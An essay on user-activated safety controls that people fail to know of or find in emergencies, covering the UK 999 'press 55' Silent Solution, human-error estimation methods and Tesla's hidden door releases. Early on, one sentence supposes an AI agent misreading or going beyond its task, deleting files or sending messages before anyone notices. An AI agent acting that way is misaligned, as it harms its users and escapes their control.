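# Safety controls that users do not know about or cannot find in an emergency

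## What a person needs in order to use a safety control

Many products and services have a safety control that does nothing until somebody uses it. An example is the Silent Solution, part of Britain's 999 emergency telephone service. A mobile caller who cannot speak, for instance because an intruder is within earshot, may have to press 55 after a recorded prompt to be put through to the police. If the caller does not press 55, the call ends.

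A safety control is any feature meant to prevent or limit harm. Many work automatically, but a user-activated control, such as the 55 prompt or the stop button for an AI agent, does nothing until a person operates it. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by acting on files, accounts, websites or devices. Its user may need to stop it because it can misread the task or go beyond it, and it may already be deleting files or sending messages by the time anyone notices. How well a user-activated control protects people depends partly on its engineering and partly on the person who has to use it. The Silent Solution is a good example for studying the person's part because its engineering is very simple.

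### The Silent Solution

The telecoms company BT runs the call centres that answer every 999 call, and its operators first ask which service the caller wants. If nobody replies, the operator may ask the caller to cough or tap the handset. If the operator still cannot tell whether a call from a mobile is genuine, they transfer it to the Silent Solution. The caller then hears a 20-second automated police message, which begins "you are through to the police" and includes a request to press 55, according to *Police can't automatically track your location if you press 55* (2023), an article by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact. The operator stays on the line and listens. A caller who stays silent and does not press 55 will be disconnected, according to *Make Yourself Heard*, a guide from the Independent Office for Police Conduct, which oversees police complaints in England and Wales.

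The Silent Solution does not apply to landlines, because people seldom dial 999 on them by accident. According to the Metropolitan Police's *How to make a silent 999 call*, an operator who hears only background noise on a landline will transfer the call to the police. A caller who is just as silent on a mobile is cut off. The government's guidance page *999 and 112* states that 77.3% of the 37.7 million emergency calls in 2024 came from mobiles.

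The system works this way because it began as a filter for silent calls. In November 2001 a Home Office minister, John Denham, told Parliament that silent calls from mobiles had been making up about a fifth of all 999 calls and tying up police control rooms. Hansard (2001), the official record of debates, shows that a switch that played a recorded message and waited for two presses of the "5" key had gone into service nationally that October. The filter treats silence as a sign of an accidental call, so somebody who is silent because she is hiding has to do something extra to show that she is there.

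Kerry Power did not know that a silent 999 caller may have to press 55 to reach the police. In December 2013 Power, who was 36 and lived in Plymouth, told the police that her former partner was stalking her. After an officer visited her, she believed that she could ring 999 and say nothing, and that the police would come because they had her details. In the early hours of 14 December the man let himself into her house with a key he had secretly had cut. She dialled 999 but did not respond to the operator, who transferred the call to the Silent Solution system. Nobody pressed 55, and the call ended without the local force being alerted. The man strangled her and rang the police himself later that morning.

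It is uncertain exactly what the officer had told Power. Channel 4 News, reporting the police watchdog's findings in 2016, said that the police had failed to explain the procedure to her. But the IOPC's *National campaign to raise awareness of the Silent Solution system* (2019) says that the investigation could not establish the officer's wording, though it was clear that Power did not know she would have to press 55. Channel 4 News also reported that she seems to have dialled and then put the phone down with the line open. If so, she probably never heard the message.

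The official bodies drew much the same lesson from her death. The watchdog recommended a national review of the guidance forces give out. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which speaks for the heads of the British forces, defended the system as a filter and as a way of getting help. But in the NPCC's *Police should review and improve the information given about Silent Solutions* (2016), Alan Todd, its lead on the matter, conceded that the system is "only effective if people understand how it works", and said the council was considering how to educate police officers as well as the public. The coroner went further, writing to the Home Secretary that the system was "not fit for purpose" and that nobody appeared to have audited or monitored whether it worked.

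In 2019 the IOPC reported "a lack of public awareness" of the Silent Solution and started a campaign. A year later, in *If you're at risk of domestic abuse, remember the Silent Solution* (2020), it said the campaign had reached more than 16 million people, but it was still worried that people in danger might not know of the service.

These judgements come from an investigation and from experience, and they do not measure how many people know. The closest thing to a measurement is a survey by the domestic abuse charity Women's Aid, which found that 49% of Britons did not know of the service. The Independent gave the sample as more than 2,200 people and reported that more than half of the women were unaware of it. The share who could actually use the service may be lower than the other 51%, because a person can have heard of it and still get the procedure wrong. Women's Aid itself described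 the service as a dedicated line, "999-55", but no such line exists. The caller dials 999, waits, and presses 55 when the message asks.

The IOPC counted around 20,000 silent 999 calls a day in 2019. Operators passed about 5,000 of them to the Silent Solution, and about 50 of those callers pressed 55. The figures don't show how many of the other 4,950 calls came from people in danger. Most may well have come from phones in pockets and from hoaxers, who had no reason to press anything, so the figures don't establish that only 1% of people know what to do. Even a small number of real calls among them would be alarming. If one in a hundred was real, that would be about 50 people a day, as many as pressed 55.

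### From danger to safety, step by step

Power's call failed at an identifiable step, and listing all the steps makes it easier to locate other failures too. A user-activated control can protect somebody only if all of the following happen.

1. The person notices the danger. Power plainly did.
2. The person knows that a control exists. She knew of 999 but had never heard of 55.
3. The person recalls the control when it matters. Having read a poster in April is no use in December if the poster does not come to mind.
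4. The person locates it. This sounds trivial for a telephone, but on many smartphones the keypad disappears during a call and the caller has to tap an icon to bring it back.
5. The person operates it correctly, which here means pressing 5 twice, after the prompt.
6. All of this happens in time. The message runs for 20 seconds, and whoever the caller is hiding from may allow her less.
7. The control works. The operator has to detect the keypress and transfer the call, and the police have to act on it. The NPCC has told Full Fact that officers will not always go out to a silent call, so callers should convey as much as they can in any way they can.

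A person who fails at any step cannot use the control, so their chance of completing the whole sequence is no higher than their chance of completing the step they are most likely to fail. For example, flawless switching equipment in Britain in 2013 would not have helped Power.

The steps are not quite independent, though. Every caller who reaches the Silent Solution hears an instruction to press 55, so a sceptic could argue that it doesn't matter whether callers knew about it beforehand. On this view, the system takes care of the second and third steps by telling callers what to do when they need to know.

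Psychologists distinguish recall, which is bringing something to mind unaided, from recognition, which is identifying something when it is presented. Recognition is generally much easier. In *The Design of Everyday Things*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman makes a related distinction between knowledge in the head and knowledge in the world. A caller who has to remember the number 55 relies on knowledge in the head, but the recorded message provides that knowledge in the world, so she only has to hear the number and follow the instruction.

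A spoken prompt helps only a caller who hears it. A caller who has laid the phone on the carpet will miss it, and one who believes that the police are already on their way has no reason to keep the phone at her ear. Prior knowledge therefore still matters, because it makes callers wait for the prompt. The sceptic's argument that a prompt makes prior knowledge unnecessary holds only for an attentive caller with twenty seconds to spare.

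### Discoverability, findability and signifiers

Norman calls a cue like the recorded message a signifier, meaning a visible, audible or tactile sign of where and how to act. He adopted the word because designers had started calling such signs "affordances", a term the psychologist James Gibson coined for the actions that a thing makes possible for a particular creature. Pressing is an affordance of a phone's keypad for anyone with a free finger, even without a signifier to show that the keys can be pressed.

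William Gaver had already pulled these two apart in a 1991 paper, *Technology Affordances*. Gaver asked two separate questions about any object: is the action really possible, and does the person have perceptual information suggesting that it is? Where both answers are yes, the affordance is perceptible. Where the action is possible but nothing indicates it, the affordance is hidden. Where something suggests an action that is not in fact available, it is false. (If the action is impossible and nothing suggests otherwise, the person rightly leaves it alone, which Gaver called a correct rejection.)

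A single Silent Solution call shows three of Gaver's four categories. Before the message plays, nothing on the phone suggests that pressing 55 has any special effect, so the affordance is hidden. It becomes perceptible when the recorded voice asks for 55. Gaver called this a sequential affordance, where one action reveals the information needed for the next. In an emergency, a person who breaks off early never reaches that information. The message's opening words, "You are through to the police", come close to a false affordance because they suggest that the caller has been connected and need only wait. She has not yet been connected, and the call will end if she only waits.

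Norman uses discoverability broadly, for whether a person can work out what actions are possible and where and how to perform them. For safety controls, it helps to separate discoverability in a narrower sense from findability. Discoverability is then how readily a person who has not heard of a control learns from the product itself that it exists and what it does. Findability is how quickly a person who already knows the control exists can locate it. A control can be easy to discover but hard to find, or the reverse. The Silent Solution is hard to discover without staying on the line, but a caller who knows about it only has to find the keypad. Conversely, a car owner who has read the handbook may know that there is a manual door release but struggle to find it in the dark.

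### Three people who do not press 55

These failures look alike to the operator, who hears a silent line and then no keypress. The callers may be in quite different positions, though some organisation could describe each of them as informed.

The first case is a person who was never told about the control. The instructions were on a police website, and perhaps on a poster in a surgery she does not visit. She is an informed user only in the sense that the information was available. She needs someone to tell her about the control or a product that lets her discover it herself. Whoever tells her must also know about it, and the NPCC acknowledged that police officers were among those who needed educating.

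Someone who heard about it and forgot is in a different position. Suppose a man saw the campaign in 2019, understood it, and years later vaguely remembers that there was some number. He would be recorded as informed, but he can't recall the number, though he may still recognize it when the voice asks for 55. A cue at the right moment will help him more than the original explanation did, and so will repetition, which is presumably why the IOPC said in 2020 that the service needed continued promotion.

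Another caller remembers exactly what to do but cannot get the keypad back on her screen. More publicity would not help her, because she is already informed and the problem is findability. It would help her more if the phone displayed the keypad as soon as the message began.

Power does not fit any of these descriptions exactly. Nobody had told her about 55, but she held a definite belief about silent calls, and it was close to the rule for landlines. That belief may have left her worse off than having none, because someone with no idea what a silent call does might have listened to find out.

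People have continued to share mistaken beliefs about the system, including that pressing 55 lets the emergency services trace the caller. Full Fact found that this claim dates back to at least 2019, and that people had shared one version more than 38,000 times on Facebook by June 2023. The Metropolitan Police now tell mobile callers that officers will usually be able to find their location, but this does not depend on pressing 55, and the police told Full Fact that a mobile call gives them only a general area. A person who had learned about 55 from that version would know that the control exists, recall it, find it and press it correctly, but she might then hang up and wait when the police still needed her help to find her.

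## When a control that depends on the user counts as protection

Kerry Power's death illustrates a general argument about user-activated controls, and the argument is short enough to set out premise by premise.

1. A measure protects people to the extent that it lowers the chance of harm or makes the harm less severe.
2. A user-activated control does neither unless somebody operates it in time.
3. People who do not know of a control, cannot recall it or cannot find it do not operate it.
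4. So a user-activated control protects people only in the share of emergencies in which somebody finds it and uses it in time.

The premises have exceptions. A panic button that a burglar can see behind a shop's till may deter him without anybody pressing it. A person groping around a dashboard may hit the right switch by luck. Neither effect is reliable enough to base a design on, but help from other people can matter much more.

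The conclusion is about a proportion, so it doesn't imply that a little-known control is worthless. Strictly, the proportion should give more weight to the emergencies that would do the most harm. If people find a control in minor emergencies but miss it in serious ones, a simple count of successes overstates how much the control protects them.

### How process engineers decide

Engineers at chemical plants routinely face this question because many of their safeguards consist of an alarm and an operator who has to respond to it. They usually estimate how much protection such a safeguard provides with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). The analyst takes one accident scenario, estimates how often the event that starts it will happen, and multiplies that frequency by each protection layer's probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the layer fails when it is needed.

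Suppose a tank starts to overfill once in ten years. A layer that fails one time in ten reduces the expected rate of spills to once in 100 years, and a second layer of the same quality reduces it to once in 1,000. If the company considers that too often, it has to add another layer.

The calculation is only reliable if the layers in it are valid. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* lists four characteristics of a valid layer: it is specific, auditable, independent and dependable. For an alarm, this roughly means that the response deals with the particular scenario, someone can check the records, the response does not fail for the same reason as another layer, and it works as often as the analyst assumed.

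The independence requirement rules out some people as well as some equipment. According to *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (Bridges, 2017), an analyst may not count on an operator to correct a problem that the same operator's mistake started. The tiredness, distraction or lack of knowledge that led to the mistake is probably still there a few minutes later.

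The usual credit for a human response that passes the tests is a failure probability of 0.1, meaning the operator responds correctly at least nine times in ten. Bridges, who runs a process-safety consultancy, wrote that some companies claim this figure because they have a written procedure and a training programme. He rejected that justification and preferred evidence from drills. In one scheme, the tester hands the operator a card describing an alarm, and the operator must show the correct response. A correct response that comes too late counts as a failure.

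Bridges also gave a test for time. The analyst adds up the time needed to detect the problem, decide what to do and do it. If the total exceeds the time before the accident becomes unavoidable, the response gets no credit. He wanted operators to have more than ten minutes for troubleshooting out in the plant and more than five in the control room. The Silent Solution message lasts 20 seconds. The comparison is a little unfair, since pressing two keys takes less thought than tracing a fault in a refinery, but in many home and car emergencies people have only seconds to act and no training.

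### Stress, unfamiliarity and lack of time

A failure probability of 0.1 is a convention for trained staff. To estimate how often people fail in other conditions, engineers use human reliability methods, which start from a basic error rate and adjust it.

One of the earliest such methods is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain developed at Sandia National Laboratories. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) explains how to apply it. The analyst breaks a job into steps, draws a tree that forks at each step into success and failure, and looks up an error rate for each fork. For example, an operator working through a long written procedure with no boxes to tick will skip a given step about once in 100 times. An operator choosing from a set of similar switches, with only labels to tell them apart,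 will pick the wrong one about three times in 1,000. On these figures, grouping the switches by function cuts that rate to once in 1,000.

These rates are for qualified staff with at least six months in the job, working on a normal day. For emergencies, Bell and Swain doubled the rates for simple step-by-step tasks and multiplied them by five for tasks that require decisions or keeping track of several things.

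HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is quicker to use. The assessor picks one of nine general types of task, each with its own basic error rate, and then chooses from a list of 38 conditions that make errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, and the assessor judges what proportion of it applies:

multiplier used = (maximum − 1) × proportion + 1

In an example from Bell and Holroyd's (2009) *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, the task is to restore a system to its original state by following a procedure, and the basic error rate is 0.003. Inexperience can multiply that rate by up to 3, but the assessor thinks that only 0.4 of that increase applies, so the multiplier is 1.8. Having to use a technique opposite to the usual one multiplies the rate by 6, and misjudging the risk multiplies it by 3.4. The final error rate is 0.003 × 1.8 ×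 6 × 3.4, or about 0.11. A job that goes wrong three times in 1,000 under good conditions therefore goes wrong about one time in nine under these, which is slightly too often for the usual LOPA credit.

SPAR-H is a simplified method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces many of SPAR-H's figures to THERP, and *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009) reproduces its worksheets for a course at the Commission. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) gives the revisions made to HEART's figures since its launch.

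The table compares the three methods. The HEART figures are maximums, and the SPAR-H figures are for diagnosis, which means working out what is wrong and what to do about it.

| Condition | THERP | HEART | SPAR-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | ×2 or ×5 for skilled staff, up to ×10 for novices | ×2 | ×2 if high, ×5 if extreme |
| Unfamiliarity or inexperience | About ×2 for novices compared with skilled staff | ×17 | ×10 |
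| Lack of time | Certain failure to diagnose within the first minute | ×11 | ×10 if barely adequate, certain failure if inadequate |
| Poor displays or controls | ×3 for similar switches not grouped by function | ×3 for inconsistent displays and procedures | ×10 if poor, ×50 if missing or misleading |

Judging by the HEART figures, unfamiliarity increases errors far more than fear does. But the evidence on fear is limited, and few experimenters can frighten volunteers as badly as a fire would. Bell and Williams raised the multiplier for emotional stress from 1.3 to 2 based on a few studies, whose results ranged from almost no effect to slightly more than double the errors.

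Suppose someone faces a task with the same basic rate of 0.003, but the task is wholly unfamiliar, time is very short and the person is badly frightened. Applying all three HEART multipliers in full gives 0.003 × 17 × 11 × 2, which is 1.12. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the assessor would record failure as certain. This does not mean that everyone would fail. The three conditions overlap, because an unfamiliar task feels more rushed and more frightening, and Bell and Holroyd listed double counting among HEART's weaknesses. But the calculation does show that a few adverse conditions can make a small error rate large.

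In Bridges' table of multipliers, which he based largely on SPAR-H, a device that is hard to find multiplies the error rate by ten. In his worked example, an operator who practises a response twice a year has a failure probability of 0.079, which is low enough for the response to receive the usual credit as protection. If the valve were also hard to find, the probability would be 0.79.

### Multiplying the steps

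The methods above are for people who have at least heard of the equipment in front of them. Members of the public often haven't, so a calculation for them has to start with whether they know that the control exists:

P(protected) = P(knows) × P(recalls | knows) × P(locates | recalls) × P(operates correctly | locates) × P(device works | operated correctly)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(recalls | knows) is the chance that a person who knows of the control recalls it. The formula assumes that the person has noticed the danger, and a step counts as a success only if it happens in time.

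In a hypothetical product, half of the users know about the control. Of those who know, 70% recall it in an emergency, 80% of those who recall it can find it, and 90% of those who find it operate it correctly. The device itself works 99.9% of the time. Multiplying these figures gives about 0.25, so the probability of failure on demand is about 0.75.

In an example of 1,000 emergencies, 500 people know of the control, 350 of them recall it, 280 of those locate it, and 252 operate it correctly. Across 4,000 such emergencies, about 1,000 people would operate the control correctly, and the device would fail for about one of them.

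Making the device perfect would therefore save one more person in roughly 4,000 emergencies. If the manufacturer instead increased the share of users who know of the control from 50% to 95%, the chance of protection would rise to about 0.48, saving about 227 more people in every 1,000 emergencies. Even if every user knew of the control, the chance would reach only about 0.50, because protection also depends on the later steps.

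It is easy to underestimate how reliable each step in a chain must be. For the whole chain to reach the 90% success rate that process engineers expect from an operator, each of the four human steps in this example would need to succeed about 97% of the time.

### When the steps share a cause

Each figure in the formula after the first describes only the people who got through the earlier steps. If a company tests each step separately on a general sample of users and then multiplies the averages, it could get the wrong answer, because the same stress affects several steps at once.

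Suppose that half of the people who know of a control stay calm in an emergency and half panic. The calm ones recall it 90% of the time and can locate it 95% of the time. For those who panic, the figures are 50% and 65%. The share who do both is 85.5% among the calm people and 32.5% among those who panic, or 59% overall. Multiplying the average rates, 70% and 80%, gives only 56%, because it ignores that the people who recall the control are mostly the calm ones, who are also more likely to be able to locate it.

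The shortcut was slightly pessimistic in this case. It would be far too optimistic if the company took its figures from a usability test where everyone is calm, because the company would then expect 85.5% to succeed.

Multiplying averages also overstates how much a backup control helps. Suppose the product has a second control that works as well as the first, and people forget each one 30% of the time. Multiplying the averages gives a 9% chance that they forget both. The correct figure is 13%, because people who panic do most of the forgetting, and they tend to forget both.

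THERP allows for this by adjusting for dependence between actions. Bell and Swain considered an action that would fail no more than once in 100 times on its own. They put its chance of failure after a related action had failed at 5% if dependence between the two was low, 15% if it was moderate and 50% if it was high. An analyst who ignored high dependence would underestimate the chance of the second failure at least fiftyfold.

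### Objections

A control that saves only a few people is still worth having. The one in the invented example protects people in about 250 of 1,000 emergencies, and removing it would be foolish if it costs little. But it shouldn't be counted as if it protected people in nearly all of them. Under LOPA, a plant can likewise keep an alarm that gets no credit in the calculation, but it can't use that alarm as a reason to leave out something better.

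Someone other than the victim may operate the control. A firefighter might know how to open a door that the people inside can't open, and an administrator might be able to shut down an account that its owner can't. A calculation that looks only at the user can therefore greatly overstate the chance of failure. If the user fails in 75% of emergencies, and a rescuer then succeeds in 60% of those, the chance of failure falls to 30%.

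Rescuers have to arrive in time, though, and must not share the user's difficulty. Bell and Swain assumed a high level of dependence between two reactor operators in the same control room. By their figures, once one operator has made a mistake, the other has about an even chance of making it too. A passenger in the same dark car who has read the same amount of the handbook is perhaps a weaker safeguard than the second operator. An administrator who has practised the procedure and works somewhere else is a better safeguard than the passenger.

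Telling people about a control protects them only by making them more likely to know of it and recall it, which is a measurable effect. Some people would argue that once the manufacturer has told the user about the control, the user is responsible for what follows. That may be a fair way to assign blame, but it doesn't change the number of people who get hurt. The argument also doesn't cover children, passengers and visitors, whom nobody told.

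The engineers who publish figures for human error admit that they are uncertain. Bell and Swain give a rate of one skipped step in 100, with a range from about one in 300 to three in 100, and the range is also based on judgement. Bell and Williams reviewed some 25,000 papers and abstracts and found only 180 with data good enough to use for HEART's multipliers. Boring and Blackman acknowledged that SPAR-H's factors may not combine by simple multiplication. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to examine how a newer method accounts for such factors.

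Bell and Holroyd described a trial that gives some evidence that the methods work. Thirty practitioners, ten for each of three methods, estimated error rates for 30 tasks whose true rates the organisers already knew. For both THERP and HEART, the estimates correlated significantly with the true rates and were reasonably accurate, though the practitioners could have been more consistent.

The argument holds even if the invented figures are somewhat too pessimistic. If the four human steps succeed 70%, 85%, 90% and 95% of the time, the control still fails in about half of all emergencies, five times as often as the usual LOPA credit allows. The uncertainty also weakens a company's claim that its control works, because the company has no better data than its critics unless it has run drills.

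### Accepting more danger

A little-known control can do harm, rather than just fail to help, if designers or users accept more danger because they believe the control will protect users.

In LOPA, a designer who counts a control that operators can't find can leave a plant less safe than if the control had been left out of the calculation. Suppose the company whose tank starts to overfill once in ten years wants no more than one spill in 1,000 years. It has an automatic cut-off that fails one time in ten, and it assumes the same failure rate for a manual valve, so by its calculation it has met the target. But the operators can't find the valve in time, and the manual response fails 75% of the time, so the tank will spill about once in 133 years. If the company had not counted the valve, it would have seen that it was short of its target and added a layer that worked. Counting the valve has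 therefore left the plant with more than seven times the spills it would otherwise have had.

Years without an accident can make this mistake hard to see. The materials for Kelly and Boring's course include an article by Sharon Beder of the University of Sydney on how engineers reduce safety margins after a run of successes. She gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986. The O-rings that sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets had shown damage after eight of the nine flights in 1985, but managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk because every flight had come back. Likewise, if nobody has yet needed a manual control, the lack of accidents is no evidence that anybody could find it.

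Users may also take more risks when they feel safer, which economists and psychologists call risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had cancelled out the benefit of compulsory safety features in cars by driving more dangerously. Other researchers have disputed the size of the effect ever since.

People who have never heard of a control can't take extra risks because of it. The users in danger of overconfidence are those who know it exists but would fail to recall, find or work it in an emergency. In the invented example, there are 248 such people in every 1,000 emergencies, about as many as the control saves. Managers and regulators may also be overconfident, because they know about the control from the specification.

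A little overconfidence is enough to cancel the benefit of a weak control. If a control fails 10% of the time, emergencies would have to become ten times as common to offset its benefit, but if it fails 75% of the time, they would only have to become a third more common.

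## Controls described in the manual but hard to find in the product

In 2023 Kevin Clouse, from the US state of Georgia, had to escape from his burning Tesla Model 3. The car had lost power and its electric doors would not open. His door also had a mechanical release, which the owner's manual explained with a picture and an arrow, but Clouse did not know where it was. He climbed into the back and broke a window with his legs. *Tesla faces NHTSA probe over Model 3 emergency door handles* (Hull, 2025) quotes his complaint that the release was "not visibly labeled, not explained upon delivery, and not intuitive in an emergency".

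Tesla had built an emergency control and documented it. But a manual does little for someone who hasn't read it.

### The electric door and its backup

In most cars, pulling the door handle moves a cable or rod that releases the latch. In a Tesla, the occupant normally presses a button and an electric mechanism releases the latch. A crash or a flat battery can leave that mechanism without power, so the car also needs a way to open the door by hand.

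Hull described earlier Bloomberg reporting that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had heard about possible safety problems while the Model 3 was in development. He still insisted on electric doors, with manual releases in case the power failed. In process engineers' terms, Tesla was counting the release as a layer of protection.

In the 2022 Tesla Model 3, occupants can open each front door mechanically by pulling up a lever in front of the window switches, according to *ODI Resume* (2026), a summary from the Office of Defects Investigation at the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The picture in the manual shows no label on the lever. The back doors have no mechanical release. In some other Teslas, rear passengers have to remove a speaker cover and pull a cable, according to Michigan Public's *China bans hidden car door handles, a design popularized by Tesla* (2026).

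The manual's "In Case of Emergency" section clearly covers opening the doors without power. A blue arrow on the illustration shows where the lever is and which way it moves. Anyone who has read that page and remembers it should be able to open a front door.

Many owners won't have read the manual. Alethea Blackler and colleagues surveyed 170 people about the products they used and reported in 2016 that most did not read manuals. Passengers have even less reason to read one. Tesla also provides the manual on the car's touchscreen, which goes dark when the power fails. A passenger in the back of a 2022 Model 3 who reads about the lever learns little except that the way out is through a front door or a window.

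The manual also tells owners to use the lever only when the car has no power or they otherwise need to. Owners who follow this advice will press the button on every ordinary journey and hardly ever practise with the lever, and even trained people forget procedures they seldom use.

Some people do find the front lever without reading the manual. Tesla owners have long complained online that new passengers pull it by mistake because it looks like a door handle. But it is easier for a passenger to find the lever by accident in daylight than for a driver to search for it in smoke.

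### Why the regulator declined to investigate

Clouse petitioned NHTSA in November 2025 to investigate the release. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) opened the review that December and summarised his allegation that the release was "hidden, unlabeled, and not intuitive to locate during an emergency". The agency denied the petition in July 2026.

Clouse had argued that the Model 3's emergency release broke Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 206, which covers door locks and latches. NHTSA replied that the standard exists to keep doors shut in a crash, so that people are not thrown out, and has no requirements for the label or location of an emergency release. The label and location of the Model 3's release therefore could not violate it.

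However, a car can meet every American standard and still have a safety defect that requires a recall. By 13 March 2026, NHTSA had found only one complaint about a concealed and unlabelled release among about 180,000 cars of that model year, and it concerned Clouse's own car. In its formal notice, NHTSA (2026) concluded that further investigation was unlikely to find a defect and that a new rule would address the issue better.

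The agency acknowledged that a concealed or hard-to-find release could trap people in a car during a fire or after a crash, and that they could die. In the same decision, it announced that it had granted another petition, for a standard requiring "a robust and obvious door egress system in all motor vehicles".

There is a good case for handling it this way, because a standard would apply to every manufacturer, whereas an investigation of one model year could at most have led to changes in those cars. Michigan Public, citing Consumer Reports, listed ten other brands with electronic door handles on some of their American models, including Audi, BMW, Ford and Volvo. NHTSA also has fewer people to run investigations. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) put the agency's staff at 554 in January 2026, down from a peak of 790 in 2024.

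Tesla did not respond to reporters' request for comment on the petition, but there are arguments in its favor. The front lever works without electricity, the manual shows it accurately, and NHTSA's review recorded no deaths linked to the alleged problem in these cars. Making the lever more prominent could also cause more people to pull it by accident, perhaps while the car is moving.

A rule would cover only new vehicles, so waiting for one would not help with the cars Clouse had asked about, which people were already driving.

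### One complaint among 180,000 cars

Few owners ever need an emergency door release, so nearly all of the 180,000 cars provide no evidence about whether people can find it. By contrast, if a model's windscreen wipers often failed, thousands of owners would notice the first time it rained, and the number of complaints would give a rough but useful idea of how common the fault was.

Some people who need the mechanical door release will die and so can't complain to NHTSA. Survivors may contact Tesla, an insurer or a lawyer without thinking of NHTSA. Those who write to NHTSA may report only that the car caught fire and the doors would not open. NHTSA was looking for complaints that the release was concealed and unlabelled, but a person who never learned it existed is unlikely to write that.

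Suppose that each year one car in 20,000 has an emergency in which somebody needs the release. Over four years, 180,000 cars would have 36 such emergencies. Suppose also that when people fail to find the release, somebody survives in 80% of cases, 10% of those survivors write to NHTSA, and half of their letters identify the release as the problem. Each failure then has a 4% chance of producing a complaint that NHTSA would count.

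| Share of emergencies in which people fail to find the release | Number of failures | Expected complaints | Chance of one complaint or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 0.36 | 95% |
| 75% | 27 | 1.08 | 71% |
| 100% | 36 | 1.44 | 58% |

On these figures, NHTSA would probably receive no more than one complaint even if nobody ever found the release, so the single complaint is very weak evidence of how easy the release is to find. It is somewhat better evidence that the total harm is limited, since thousands of failures would probably have produced more complaints. A regulator can reasonably consider that total when deciding where to send its investigators, but a low total doesn't mean that the release will help the next person who needs it.

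Bloomberg counted at least 15 deaths over about a decade, in a dozen incidents where occupants or rescuers could not open the doors of a Tesla that had crashed and caught fire. The count covers all of Tesla's models and includes cases where the problem was opening the door from outside. It cannot show how many of the dead would have escaped if the door release had been easier to find.

### China's recall and the new rules

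A month after NHTSA's decision, Tesla and eight other carmakers announced recalls of about 4.27 million cars in China, mostly because of their emergency door releases. *Tesla, Eight Other Carmakers Issue China's Largest NEV Recall* (Huang, 2026) describes this as the country's biggest recall across several brands over a single design issue. Tesla accounted for 2.98 million of the cars. The releases were hard to spot because they were similar in colour to the trim around them, according to *Tesla to recall 3 million EVs in China over door-handle risk* (Global Times, 2026).

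The National's *Tesla begins record vehicle recall in China over hidden door handles* (2026) reports that Tesla told the Chinese regulator that people might have difficulty identifying the releases after a severe crash and a loss of power. That statement supports Clouse's main point. NHTSA said that carmakers had not notified it of plans for a similar recall in the United States. The two countries' decisions don't necessarily conflict, because their laws differ and the cars may too.

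The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tesla recalls 3 million EVs in China over door handle safety* (2026) reported that Tesla agreed to label the door releases and update the software so that the windows open automatically after a crash. The labels help people who can see and understand them. An open window could also help a child in the back who has never heard of a door release, and it gives rescuers a way in. But the windows may not open if the crash cuts the power first.

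Labels also take time to reach the cars. Tesla planned to have free stickers in its stores by the end of September and allowed three years for the programme, according to Internet Info Agency's *Tesla Responds to Recall of Nearly 3 Million Vehicles* (2026).

China's standard GB 48001-2026 requires new cars to have a mechanical release on the inside and outside of every door except the tailgate. According to Gasgoo's *Mandatory Standard for Auto Door Handles Released with Comprehensive Details*, the inside release must be in plain view with nothing in front of it, either on the door or within 300 mm of the door's edge. It must also have a permanent, high-contrast symbol at least 10 mm by 7 mm. Günnel, in *China's Authorities Issue Standard for Retractable Vehicle Door Handles*, gives symbol dimensions ten times as large, probably because of a unit conversion error.

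Manufacturers have to test whether the door mechanism works with the power off and after a crash. These tests don't show whether someone unfamiliar with the car can find the handle, although the rules on visibility should make that more likely.

Günnel reported that most of the standard applies to newly approved models from January 2027 and all of it from January 2028. Models that already have approval have until January 2029 to comply.

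The United States is much further behind. NHTSA has agreed to start work on a rule but may still decide not to issue one. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, did not expect manufacturers to have to comply before 2030 even if the work went quickly, according to Claims Journal's *US to Begin Work on New Car Door Safety Rules* (2026). NHTSA's record supports his caution. Congress ordered it to issue 22 rules between 2012 and 2015, and by 2022 it had completed six, all late, Legis1 reported.

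Representative Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a bill in early 2026 to require new cars to have manual door releases and a way for rescuers to get in when the power is off. A federal bill on the subject would require NHTSA to issue a final rule, according to the Colorado Department of Transportation's *NHTSA starts rulemaking process that would require obvious door handles*.

### A release for children who have never heard of it

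American regulators had already dealt with a similar problem in another part of the car. Over three weeks in the summer of 1998, eleven children died in three incidents after shutting themselves in car trunks (boots, in Britain). The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 19 such deaths in nine incidents between 1987 and 1998. The victims were small children, so instructions in a manual could not have helped them.

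Janette Fennell was already campaigning for trunk releases. In 1995 kidnappers had locked her and her husband in the trunk of their car, and the couple escaped only because they happened to find the release cable in the dark. The organisation she founded is now called Kids and Car Safety.

FMVSS 401, which NHTSA issued in 2000, requires a release inside the trunk of every passenger car built since September 2001. A manual release must have a feature, such as lighting or phosphorescence, that makes it easy to see with the lid closed. Many manufacturers fit a handle that glows in the dark, often marked with a picture of a person jumping out of a car. Manufacturers can instead fit an automatic release that detects a person inside and opens the trunk within five minutes.

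General Motors tested trunk release handles with small children while developing its own, and some of the children did not use them. A glowing handle is therefore not a complete solution for a frightened three-year-old, who may not connect the handle with the lid or may wait for an adult. The automatic release does not require the child to do anything, but its sensor has to work.

Even so, Kids and Car Safety has repeatedly said that it knows of no death in a trunk that had one of these releases. Three boys died in a car trunk in Camden, New Jersey, in 2005, but the car was a Toyota built before the rule.

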